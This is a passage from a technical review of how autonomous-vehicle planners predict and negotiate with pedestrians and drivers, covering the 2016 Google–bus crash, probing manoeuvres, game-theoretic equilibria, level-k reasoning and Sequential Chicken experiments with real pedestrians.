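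Newer planners avoid part of the problem. *INTERACT*, the planner by Distelzweig and colleagues, uses a network that predicts everyone's movements one short step at a time. After each step, the software replaces the car's predicted movement with the planned one, so predictions of other drivers' movements can depend on what the car has already done but not on what it will do later. Distelzweig and colleagues describe this as exact conditioning, but it computes an intervention, because it fixes the car's steps without adjusting the probabilities of everyone else's earlier steps. The network can still be misled by cues missing from the driving logs. A human driver often creeps forward because a pedestrian has just waved the driver on, and if the log does not record the wave, the network can learn that creeping forward makes pedestrians stop.

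### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars, a Lexus RX450h, hit a city bus in Mountain View, California. Google had to file an accident report, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published and Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016) quotes. According to the report, the car was in a wide lane and had stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. When the light ahead turned green, traffic in the lane moved past the car, and the bus approached from behind. The car was trying to move back towards the centre of the lane to get around the sandbags.

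The car predicted, and its test driver expected, that the bus would slow or let the car continue, according to the report passage quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (Shepardson, 2016). The test driver had seen the bus in the left mirror, according to Live Science. About three seconds later the car, moving at less than 2 mph, touched the side of the bus, which was moving at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt, but the car lost a sensor and damaged a fender and a wheel.

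Those speeds suggest that the bus driver had little to respond to. In three seconds, a bus at 15 mph covers about 20 metres, while a car at 2 mph covers less than 3. The driver would have seen a nearly stationary car near the edge of a wide lane, which may not have looked as if it was moving into the bus's path. The video described in Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016) also shows little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it, so the move could work only if the bus slowed down.

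Google accepted some of the responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved, according to the Associated Press's *DMV*. It then adjusted its software to expect less cooperation from buses and other large vehicles, the Associated Press reported. This correction to the car's model of the driver behind it should help in future encounters with buses, but it doesn't address drivers of any vehicle who haven't noticed the car.

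The test driver made the same prediction as the software, which suggests that the prediction was reasonable. The agreement also means that the human backup offered no protection, because test drivers have no reason to step in if their predictions about other people are as optimistic as the planner's.

### Finding out with a small move

A car can sometimes test whether a person will respond before it relies on the response. It makes a small, reversible move, such as edging forward, and watches what the person does.

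In the crossing example with 1 unresponsive walker in 100, where the car should yield, suppose that edging forward takes the car 1 second. Suppose also that 95 percent of responsive walkers visibly slow down when it does, and that 5 percent of unresponsive ones slow down anyway. If the walker slows, the chance that she is unresponsive falls to about 1 in 1,900, and the car can go with an expected loss of half a second. If she does not slow, the chance rises to 16 percent, and the car yields. Averaged over both outcomes, the car loses about 1.7 seconds if it edges forward first, compared with 4 if it yields straight away. This result depends on the car still being able to stop after edging forward, and on how clearly people's reactions separate the two groups.

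Sadigh and colleagues built this into the car's objective. The software keeps a set of possible reward functions for the other driver, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as she drives. The car's own reward then gains a term for what it learns:

reward = usual reward + λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

Uncertainty here is entropy, which for two possibilities is highest at fifty-fifty and zero when the answer is known. The weight λ sets how much the car will give up to reduce that uncertainty. In simulation, the uncertainty term alone made the car nudge into a neighbouring lane, brake lightly in front of someone and inch into an intersection.

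Eight volunteers then drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car judged their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. Averaged over probing and watching, it estimated a 66 percent chance that attentive drivers were attentive, and a 34 percent chance that distracted drivers were. When people were distracted, the car returned to its own lane, or backed up at the intersection to leave them space.

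The software had two types of driver to choose from, and Sadigh made the distracted type by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. It therefore represents a driver who hasn't seen the car as if they cared less about hitting it. The two may behave alike for a second or two, but a distracted driver who suddenly looks up is likely to brake hard, unlike one who doesn't mind a collision. Sadigh also reports that with the car's ordinary objective, which traded off safety against reaching a goal, it sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it.

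The clearest comparison between probing and mere confidence is *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, August 2026), which tested five planners in the nuPlan simulator among cars that ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five used the same prediction network and search method. One was an ordinary predict-then-plan system, and the other four predicted how others would react to the car. Of these four, one considered reactions only to the plan the car had already chosen, another considered only the most likely reaction to each new plan, and a third considered several reactions but kept their probabilities fixed as the plan unfolded. The full planner let those probabilities change, so it could predict that a firm move would soon reveal whether the other driver was going to yield.

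| Planner | On-ramp: collisions | On-ramp: time to merge | Lane change: merges completed | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 37.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Reactions to existing plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 56.25% | 5% | 10% |
| Single likeliest reaction | 20% | 7.5 s | 62.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions, fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 56.25% | 10% | 30% |
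| Full planner, with probing | 0% | 8.3 s | 75% | 0% | 5% |

On the on-ramp, the three planners that predicted reactions but could not probe merged sooner than the predict-then-plan planner and crashed more often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the crashes to the planners overestimating how cooperative the approaching driver was, and so underestimating the chance of a collision. All five planners had the same penalty for collision risk, but it did not prevent these crashes because the three planners had calculated that the risk was low.

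The full planner probes because of how it calculates risk; it has no separate reward for information. When the other driver might either yield or keep going, the forecast covers a lot of road and most plans look dangerous. A plan that would quickly reveal what the driver will do narrows the forecast, so it scores better. In the uncooperative cases, the forecast soon moved towards "will not yield", and the car waited for the lane to clear.

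Each scenario had only 20 runs, though the lane-change figures are all multiples of one-sixteenth and so seem to come from 16. On the on-ramp, collision rates of 25 and 10 percent mean 5 collisions and 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A planner with a true collision rate of 14 percent would still complete 20 runs without a crash about one time in twenty. The ranking is more convincing than any single number, because the full planner had the fewest collisions on the on-ramp and the left turn, the most completed lane changes and the fewest deadlocks. Overconfidence does not explain every result in the table. On the left turn, two of the planners that expected reactions got stuck more often than predict-then-plan did, and also crashed more often.

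The simulated drivers followed fixed rules, and real people's reactions may be harder to read. A planner that prefers plans with predictable outcomes is also vulnerable to the errors described earlier. If its network has wrongly learned from logs that people nearly always yield to a firm move, the planner will rate firm moves as both informative and safe, and the car will discover the error only when it makes such a move. How much this matters depends on how early in the move the other driver's reaction becomes visible and whether the car can still stop by then.

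## People and machine as players who anticipate each other

When a self-driving car edges forward to see whether another driver will yield, that driver may edge forward too, to make the car give way. A leader-follower planner cannot represent this, because it assumes that the person only reacts. If neither side moves first, each side's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, so a planner has to work out both actions together.

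Treating one player as the leader and the others as followers can distort the result. In a simulated example from *ALGAMES* (2019), a slow car modeled as the leader cuts in front of a fast one. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) argue that leader-follower planning tends to make one vehicle too aggressive and the others too cautious. They look for a Nash equilibrium instead.

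### Games that unfold over time

In a dynamic game, the players' actions change a shared situation, and each player has a loss that adds up over the planning period. In a general-sum game, one player's loss isn't necessarily another's gain. Traffic is general-sum because both sides lose in a collision.

Let π_R be the machine's path over the next few seconds and π_H the person's, with costs J_R and J_H. The two paths form a Nash equilibrium if

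J_R(π_R, π_H) ≤ J_R(π′_R, π_H) for every other path π′_R the machine could take

J_H(π_R, π_H) ≤ J_H(π_R, π′_H) for every other path π′_H the person could take

Each path is therefore a best response to the other. The planner needs an estimate of J_H to find such a pair, but it uses the estimate only for prediction, as a leader-follower planner does.

### Three equilibria at the crossing

In the crossing example, "car goes, walker yields" is an equilibrium. The car loses nothing and would lose 4 seconds by yielding, while the walker loses 4 seconds and would lose 1,000 by going. "Walker goes, car yields" is an equilibrium for the same reasons, with the roles reversed. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either could save 4 seconds by going.

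The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Going and yielding are equally good for the car only if the walker goes with the break-even probability of 0.4 percent. By the same reasoning, the car also goes 0.4 percent of the time. Both then wait in 0.996², or 99.2 percent, of encounters, and they collide in about 1 in 62,500. Each expects to lose 4 seconds, which is no better than always yielding.

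Each side's probability of going depends on the *other* side's losses. If the walker's loss from a collision were 10,000 seconds instead of 1,000, the car would go a tenth as often, and the walker would go as often as before. People are unlikely to behave like this.

When both wait, they face the same choice again. Suppose every round of waiting costs 4 seconds and both players foresee this. A player who yields now loses 4 seconds and, if the other yields too, whatever the next round costs. In the mixed equilibrium this must equal the expected loss from going, which is 1,000p seconds if the other side goes with probability p in each round:

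1,000p = 4 + (1 − p) × 1,000p

This gives p = 6.3 percent. Each side now expects to lose 63 seconds, and about 3 percent of encounters end in a collision, because players who foresee a long standoff take more risks to end it. In Sequential Chicken, which *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested with real pedestrians, the two sides also choose repeatedly.

The pedestrian-crossing game in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) has a similar structure. It always has an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. When the pedestrian has little fear of a jaywalking penalty, there can be a second equilibrium. In it, the pedestrian crosses half the time and the vehicle keeps its speed a quarter of the time, so in one encounter out of eight the pedestrian steps in front of a car that is not slowing down.

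### Finding an equilibrium by taking turns

One way to compute an equilibrium is iterative best response. The planner guesses what the walker will do, finds the car's best response, then finds the walker's best response to that, and repeats until neither changes. The car ends up going if the planner first guesses that the walker will yield, and yielding if it first guesses that she will go. If the planner instead updates both players at once, starting with both going, they switch to yielding, then back to going, and never settle.

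Distelzweig and colleagues use a gentler version in *Driving is a Game*. A rule-based generator proposes 128 paths for the car, and a neural network predicts five for each nearby road user, covering the next four seconds. Every path has a weight. In each round, the planner takes the road users one at a time, starting with the car, and scores each of their paths against the weighted paths of everyone else. It then updates the weights:

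new weight = old weight × e^(c × R)

R is the path's score for distance, progress and comfort, and c, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in its game-based model of that road user. When c is 1, a path that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7 each round. After ten rounds, the car takes its best path.

The planner updates the car first, in response to the network's forecast, so the initial forecast determines which equilibrium the planner finds. With full best responses at the crossing, the car would yield if the forecast gave the walker more than a 0.4 percent chance of going, and the walker's best response would then be to go.

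Other methods compute all the players' paths together. The solver in *ALGAMES* (2021) looks for paths that satisfy every player's conditions for an optimum at once. On average it took 38 milliseconds for two merging cars, 89 for three and 860 for four. It generally finds the equilibrium nearest its starting guess. Because it checks only whether small changes to a path would help, it can miss a completely different manoeuvre that would be better for a car, such as overtaking on the other side.

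Engle and colleagues rule this out by searching a network of possible movements and checking whether any robot in each candidate set of paths could do better by switching only its own path to another in the network. The method took a few milliseconds for two robots at a simple crossroads, but more than six minutes for three robots in one open-space test.

### When planners choose different equilibria

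The car's planner and the walker can each reason correctly and still collide, because the crossing has one equilibrium where the car goes first and another where the walker does. If they settle on different equilibria, either both go or both wait. This is the equilibrium selection problem. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) gives an example from a chase, in which the pursuer's planner predicts that the other player will turn right at a boundary, while that player's own planner has chosen left.

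Frequent replanning may resolve mismatches between the players' predictions. In a test in *ALGAMES*, two simulated cars at a ramp each planned both cars' movements, starting from deliberately different guesses. Their predictions initially differed significantly in a third of 100 runs, but in only two runs after replanning. In some runs, one of the equilibria probably became physically impossible as the cars moved.

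In simulations by Engle and colleagues, by contrast, most cases ended in a collision when the robots followed different equilibria. In almost all of the scenarios, replanning at every step did not prevent collisions. This is probably because each robot picked the equilibrium that was best for itself at every step, so neither yielded in response to new observations. The cars at the ramp were not programmed with this preference.

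Several methods try to get the players to agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), which found several equilibria in many tasks for robot arms, first discards any that are worse for everyone. This does not help at the crossing, where each of the two pure equilibria is the best outcome for one side. Engle and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the lowest shared cost:

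shared cost = α × (cost to robot 1) + (1 − α) × (cost to robot 2)

At a simulated intersection, robot 1 went first whenever α was at least 0.5, and robot 2 went first otherwise. In the crossing example, equal weights produce a tie, so someone has to decide whose time counts for more. The method also works only if everybody uses the same α. Right-of-way rules settle who has priority among human drivers, but only when both drivers know and follow them.

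A robot can also try to infer which equilibrium people are already following and fit in with it. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, tested this in simulated navigation among people. The robot predicted people's paths more accurately, and all players, including the robot, met their own objectives better. The approach suits people who have already made up their minds, because two players who each try to fit in with the other may get stuck, as when two people who meet in a corridor keep stepping to the same side.

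### Simulated traffic and one real driver

Equilibrium planning can reduce freezing in simulation. *ALGAMES* compared it with predict-then-plan on a crowded highway, where a car had to merge within six seconds. The predict-then-plan car, which predicted that every other car would keep a constant velocity, froze in 85 of 100 runs. The equilibrium planner merged in 96.

More recent results, published by Distelzweig and colleagues in December 2025, are less one-sided. The most informative comparison is with SPDM, which supplies their planner's candidate paths. SPDM chooses among those paths by assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of how each planner chooses. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

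| Test | Learned traffic: SPDM | Learned traffic: game-based | Rule-based traffic: SPDM | Rule-based traffic: game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive lane changes | 63.40 | 70.03 | 84.07 | 84.53 |
| Hard scenarios | 75.01 | 75.72 | 80.75 | 83.00 |
| Routine driving | 88.53 | 87.36 | 92.72 | 92.75 |
| Random scenarios | 89.50 | 86.50 | 92.54 | 93.01 |

Distelzweig and colleagues emphasise an 11 percent improvement, from 63.40 to 70.03, over 30 lane-change scenarios in learned traffic, which imitates human driving more closely than rule-based traffic does. In the same learned traffic, the game-based planner did worse than SPDM on routine and random scenarios. In the rule-based traffic, the team added a filter that used constant-velocity forecasts to remove candidate paths, because the learned network predicted those simulated cars poorly.

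Their results for each round of updating also raise doubt about how much the game-theoretic part of the method helps. On the random scenarios, with rule-based traffic and no filter, the score was 61.88 before the first round, 89.89 after one and 90.92 after ten. In the first round the car only responds to the forecast, as in ordinary predict-then-plan. The back-and-forth in later rounds, which makes the method game-theoretic, added about one point. It may add more in lane changes, where the method's overall advantage is larger.

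Distelzweig and colleagues also tried a network that forecasts everyone's paths jointly, and scores fell on every benchmark they reported. They explain that a joint forecast commits everyone to one way of resolving the encounter, while separate forecasts let the planner choose the one that suits its own car. That freedom helps when the other cars adapt, but the robots in Engle and colleagues' tests collided because both sides were free to choose.

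All of these tests used only simulated people. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) says that popular simulators typically use simple rules or replay recorded paths for the other vehicles, so they fail to capture how real drivers interact. A planner may score well mainly because it suits the simulator's drivers.

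Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested their planner with a human driver. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the paths open to each player depend on the other's path, since two cars cannot be in the same place at once. At the crossing, this would rule out "both go". The model also assumes that the other driver treats avoiding a collision as an absolute requirement, which a driver who has not seen the car cannot do.

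Their software gives each pair of paths a score:

distance from equilibrium = most the car could save by changing only its own path + most the other driver could save by changing only theirs

The score is zero at an equilibrium. In the original crossing table, the score is 8 seconds if both wait and 1,992 seconds if both go. The software searches for a pair of paths with a score near zero by improving a set of random guesses. Over 100 runs with the largest set of paths, the search took an average of 48.5 milliseconds. To save time, the software compares each path with only a sample of alternatives, so it can miss a better one and report an equilibrium that does not exist.

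The road test took place on a closed track in Versailles, at an intersection without signals. An automated Renault Zoé and a human-driven car approached from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one scenario, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the other car had cleared the area. In the other, it crossed first while the human driver was still far away. Naidja and colleagues did not compare their planner with another in this test, and the cars' positions largely settled which would go first. The test shows that the software can run in a real car, but gives little evidence of how it would handle close encounters in which either car could go first.

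### Whether people play the equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nash equilibrium planning assumes every player chooses perfectly and fully understands how the others choose. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests this directly by linking a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator. Each of 32 driver-pedestrian pairs met 40 times, at zebra crossings and unmarked ones, with the car arriving after different intervals. Both people were asked to imagine they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe.

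Kalantari and colleagues compared Nash models with a behavioural model, in which each side's preference builds up gradually, and with some randomness, as it revises its guess about the other. The behavioural model's errors in predicting who went first were 70 percent smaller than the baseline Nash model's at zebra crossings and 67 percent smaller at unmarked ones. The two models assumed different payoffs, but the behavioural model still fitted better than a Nash model with the same payoffs. A simple statistical formula based on the type of crossing, the car's arrival time and how long the pedestrian had waited also did better than the Nash models.

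The paper's full title, which states that these interactions "Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium", is too broad, because Kalantari and colleagues tested only the mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. At the zebra crossings, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, and all 32 did when the car was further away. The pure equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes and the driver yields describes this well. The study is strong evidence against the mixed equilibrium, but people may still follow a pure one that depends on the road markings.

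In laboratory games, many people think only a step or two ahead. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, and a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18. The equilibrium mostly involves asking for 15 to 17, and *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that students departed from it significantly. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) classified a substantial fraction of players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as level-1 or level-2, and found that experience predicted higher levels.

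Suppose a level-0 player at the crossing goes or yields with equal probability. A level-1 player expects to lose 500 seconds by going, so it yields. A level-2 player expects the other to yield, so it goes. Two level-1 players therefore both wait, and two level-2 players collide. These results depend on the assumption about level-0 players, which is the least secure part of the model. In one version of the 11–20 game, *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found that people's ideas of a non-strategic choice were spread over many numbers, whereas the standard model assumes everyone would say 20.

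### Drivers who trust the rules

Drivers may do very little of this reasoning. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, describes a driver who expects others to follow traffic norms until they visibly break them. The simulated driver imagines many paths for an approaching car, giving more weight to those in which the car stays in its lane or yields when it should. If the car breaks a norm, the driver starts to take other violations seriously. The driver keeps to the current plan until enough surprise has built up, then considers a limited number of new plans.

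Schumann and colleagues compared this model with people in a driving simulator when an oncoming car suddenly steered towards their lane. Most people steered around the car when it cut across steeply or came only partly into the lane. At an angle in between, most people crashed. The model crashed in 82.3 percent of runs at that angle, partly because it still expected the other car to return to its own lane. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6 percent. The model did not reproduce how people's steering times varied between the three angles.

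On an ordinary street, this account and the game-theoretic one often predict the same behaviour. The norm that pedestrians go first at a zebra crossing selects one of the pure equilibria, so neither side gains by departing from it alone. The accounts differ when someone breaks the norm. An equilibrium planner models the other driver as making the best response immediately, but a driver who trusts norms takes time to accept what is happening. In the simulator study, people typically braked or steered about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to turn, although part of that time passed before the danger was obvious. A car that pushes in without priority and depends on an immediate response may therefore need people to react faster than they can.

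The norm-based model has so far been tested mainly on emergencies. It assumes the other vehicle will not react to the driver, and the computer-controlled cars in the simulator studies did not negotiate for priority. The model explains well why people respond late, but not yet how two drivers at a junction work out who goes first.

### Planning for people who do not play perfectly

One response to these findings is to keep the game-theoretic model but allow both players to make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose as the noisy follower does, and each accounts for the other's mistakes. Lian and colleagues fitted such a model to recorded left turns, using a neural network to estimate how rational drivers were in each situation. They report that the model was more realistic in simulation than Nash models.

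Noise does not solve the selection problem, though. When β, which sets how reliably people choose, is 1 per second, the crossing still has three solutions. In two of them, one side goes about 98 percent of the time and the other almost never does. In the third, each side goes about 0.9 percent of the time. The formula also still poorly describes someone who has not seen the car.

A second reply is to treat inattentive people as a separate type and give the planner a probability that it is facing one. If 1 percent of pedestrians step out without looking and the car cannot identify them, that is enough, as before, to make it yield whatever the attentive pedestrians do. Attentive pedestrians who know this will cross, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one where the car yields and they cross.

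If 1 percent of drivers are inattentive too, an attentive walker who goes has an expected loss of at least 10 seconds, and the only equilibrium is for attentive walkers and drivers both to wait. Accounting for each other's inattention makes both sides more cautious, but they stall unless they can signal or learn who is paying attention.

The planner can also fall back on a simpler model when people do not behave as the game predicts. *Driving is a Game* does this with a confidence value, c. At each step, the software compares a driver's actual position with two predictions, one from the game and one from the original forecast. Suppose the game predicted that the driver would brake and be 10 metres away, the original forecast predicted 12 metres, and the driver is at 12. If the typical error is 1 metre, confidence in the game falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The planner then changes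 that driver's forecast much less in each round, and the car's behaviour moves back towards predict-then-plan. Distelzweig and colleagues found that this kept the car further from potential collisions, especially in lane changes, and had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score.

The fallback has two weaknesses. The game may predict that a driver will start braking in two seconds, while the forecast predicts that the driver will keep going. The two predictions are the same until then, so a distracted driver's behavior gives the software no reason to lower its confidence in the game. The original forecast may also be no safer than the game, as Cruise's left-turn crash showed.

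## People who learn how the machine behaves

Most of the planners described so far treat each encounter as if it were the first, but people remember earlier ones. Someone who crosses the same street every morning learns how the cars there behave, and a fleet running one version of its software behaves much the same way every day. A planner that ignores this history can choose the best move in every encounter and still lead people to form habits that slow the machine down.

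### Why a car that always yields may get stuck

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, made the best-known version of this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018). He treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today, pedestrians let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, who might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

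In his summary of *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians who know an automated car is attentive and law-abiding can step out and expect it to stop. Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. Automated cars might also cut in front of each other, since each can be expected to brake for the other.

In the crossing example, a walker who is certain the car will yield goes first. If 15 such walkers arrive one after another, the car loses 60 seconds. If the first walker had waited 4 seconds, the car would have gone and the other 14 would have lost no time. Going first wastes time overall, but no single walker has a reason to wait.

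Some researchers call this the freezing robot problem too, although the car's forecast here is right: if it yields, people will go.

Millard-Ball sees benefits in the prospect as well as a threat. He expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and fining jaywalkers, or by giving streets over to pedestrians.

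### What people would have to know and want

The argument depends on people knowing which cars will stop. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball's paper acknowledges that pedestrians may be unable to tell which cars drive themselves while automated and human-driven cars share the road. That uncertainty protects automated cars for a long time. A pedestrian at the crossing should go only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 0.4 percent. If human drivers would fail to stop for her 1 time in 10 and she cannot tell the cars apart, she should step out only if more than 96 percent of them are automated. Uncertainty gives a robotaxi much less protection, because anyone can recognise it by the sensors on its roof.

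A pedestrian who recognises the car still doesn't know how reliably it stops. To learn from her own experience that it fails less than 0.4 percent of the time, she would need about 750 encounters without a failure, as many as a fleet would need to learn the same about pedestrians. Nobody keeps such a count, so people will go by a few encounters and what they hear, and they may step out too readily or too rarely.

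The car must also be physically able to stop, a condition that Millard-Ball states himself. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe a "crash zone" around a pedestrian, inside which neither side can prevent a collision. It combines the distance a car covers before it starts to brake with its braking distance:

crash zone = v t + v² / (2 μ g)

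Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.8, the zone is 11 metres long at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and 35 metres long at twice that speed. On a fast road, even a car programmed to yield may be unable to stop in time for someone who steps out late.

People must also want to save the time and not mind delaying others to do it. Crossing first delays the car exactly as long as waiting would delay the pedestrian, so even if she cares somewhat about the passengers, she would wait only if she valued their time above her own. If the car is an empty robotaxi, she has no reason to wait.

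But the car needs only one walker to wait. If one in five hangs back out of politeness or nerves, on average four cross first and the car loses 16 seconds. It gets stuck only if almost everyone crosses whenever they can.

Law and habit are the remaining restraints on pedestrians. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts tourists in Rome, who hesitate and then dash across, with residents, who walk calmly into the traffic because they know how local drivers behave. The example supports Millard-Ball in one respect, since it shows that people adapt to the drivers around them. It also suggests that newcomers need time to adapt.

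A pedestrian who has grown used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may also do it in front of a human driver, who may not stop in time. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which the mismatch between automated and human-driven cars could cause more crashes during the transition to automated driving.

### Sequential Chicken

If always yielding invites people to go first, a car could sometimes refuse to yield. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) use a model called Sequential Chicken to work out how often. A car and a pedestrian, each some number of squares away, approach the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). Each loses time when delayed. If they reach the crossing point together, each suffers a much larger loss, also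 measured in seconds.

The value of a position, written v(y, x), is what each side can expect from there on if both play well. It depends on the values of the four positions that could come next:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

These four values form a small game, and v(y, x) is what the two sides get at its equilibrium. Each value depends on others closer to the crossing point, and this recursion always ends because neither side can stop completely. The software starts from the final positions, where somebody has crossed or both have collided, and works outwards.

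A simplified version with the numbers of the crossing example shows what comes out. The two sides are level, with n turns left. If one slows, it loses 4 seconds and the other goes through at no cost. If both slow, each loses 4 seconds and they are still level. If they are level when the turns run out, they collide and each loses 1,000 seconds. Let L_n be the expected loss with n turns left. At the mixed equilibrium,

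L_n = L_{n−1} / 2 + 2

chance of slowing = 1/2 − 2 / L_{n−1}

| Turns left | Chance that each side slows | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 5 s |
| 8 | 33% | 8 s |
| 6 | 44% | 20 s |
| 4 | 48% | 66 s |
| 2 | 50% | 253 s |

Each side probably keeps going at first, but its chance of slowing rises as the danger approaches, to at most one half. Most encounters end early, when one side slows and the other does not. When the two sides start ten turns away from a collision, about 1 encounter in 470 ends in one. If a collision were as bad as a delay of a million seconds and the two sides had 20 turns, about 1 in 500,000 would.

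Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision. This follows for the mixed equilibrium, which they select using their own rule. In another equilibrium, the car always yields and the pedestrian always goes, so there are no collisions. The model therefore does not show that safe driving is irrational. It gives the risk a car must accept to win some encounters when no signal, marking or custom settles who goes first.

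Results are less settled when one side would lose more in a collision, as is usual when a car meets a pedestrian. In Camara and Fox's review, the weaker side yields more. In a 2026 paper by Soni and Fox, the stronger side yields less and the weaker side's behaviour stays the same. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, neither result holds, because a larger loss for the pedestrian makes the *car* go less often.

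### A real car that plays chicken

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, published in April 2026, Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox ran Sequential Chicken on a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers walked across its path 20 times. The vehicle, large enough for one passenger, moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. To match its slow pace, the volunteers had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed.

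Every half second, the software checked whether the two would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If so, it looked up their positions in the solved game and used the equilibrium probabilities to choose at random whether to keep its speed or halve it. It assumed a collision carried a penalty of 100 seconds for each side.

Ordinary navigation software would have stopped for the volunteers or steered around them, so Soni and Fox erased people from the vehicle's map. The only safeguard was an operator on board, who could cut the power by letting go of a switch. The volunteers knew about the operator and that an emergency stop would count as a failed crossing.

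The experiment produced 5,773 data points, of which 572 were moments of conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of these, and slowed immediately in 26 percent. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded by 4 metres from the crossing point, but almost all had by the end if the car had not. Sequential Chicken reproduced this pattern closely when Soni and Fox set the penalty for a collision at 3 seconds, except in the last metre, where the model predicted that about half of the remaining pedestrians would yield and nearly all did.

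Nobody would accept a leg injury to save 3 seconds, but the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and would hardly have hurt anyone. The operator made three emergency stops, all for people who said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Soni and Fox suggest that the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of being close to the vehicle.

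Earlier work by the same group supports the view that people were responding to the safety of the laboratory. Camara and Fox report that pairs of people walking towards each other in a lab also behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a 3-second delay. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit participants, the equivalent delay was close to infinite. Because the experiment used a slow vehicle and an operator, it doesn't show how often a car at normal speed would have to keep going before people stopped stepping out.

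To get more close encounters, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point nearer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. This pushes the results towards an even split, so the 57 percent doesn't measure how pushy pedestrians are, either.

Soni and Fox also pooled each person's 20 crossings, so they did not test whether people grew bolder with experience, and they did not include a vehicle that always yields for comparison. The close fit is evidence that people yield more as a conflict gets nearer, which many other models would also predict, but it does not show that playing chicken gets a car through faster.

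### Learning how often a car stops

Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, did study learning. They use a leader-follower game that the same two players repeat. The car's software commits to stopping with a fixed probability p. The other person does not know p and estimates it from experience:

estimate of p = encounters in which the car stopped / all encounters so far

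Their example has these payoffs, where higher is better:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | car 0, pedestrian 2 | car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| Car proceeds | car 2, pedestrian 0 | car −8, pedestrian 1 |

Crossing is worth 2 to the pedestrian, or 1 if she goes before the car has yielded, because she risks a jaywalking fine. The −8 is the car's loss from an emergency stop, which always works in this game, so she never gets hurt. She does better by waiting if the car yields more than half the time.

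The fine reverses Millard-Ball's prediction, because a pedestrian now has more reason to wait for the car the more reliably it stops. But the fine does not help a car that always stops, since that car still never goes first.

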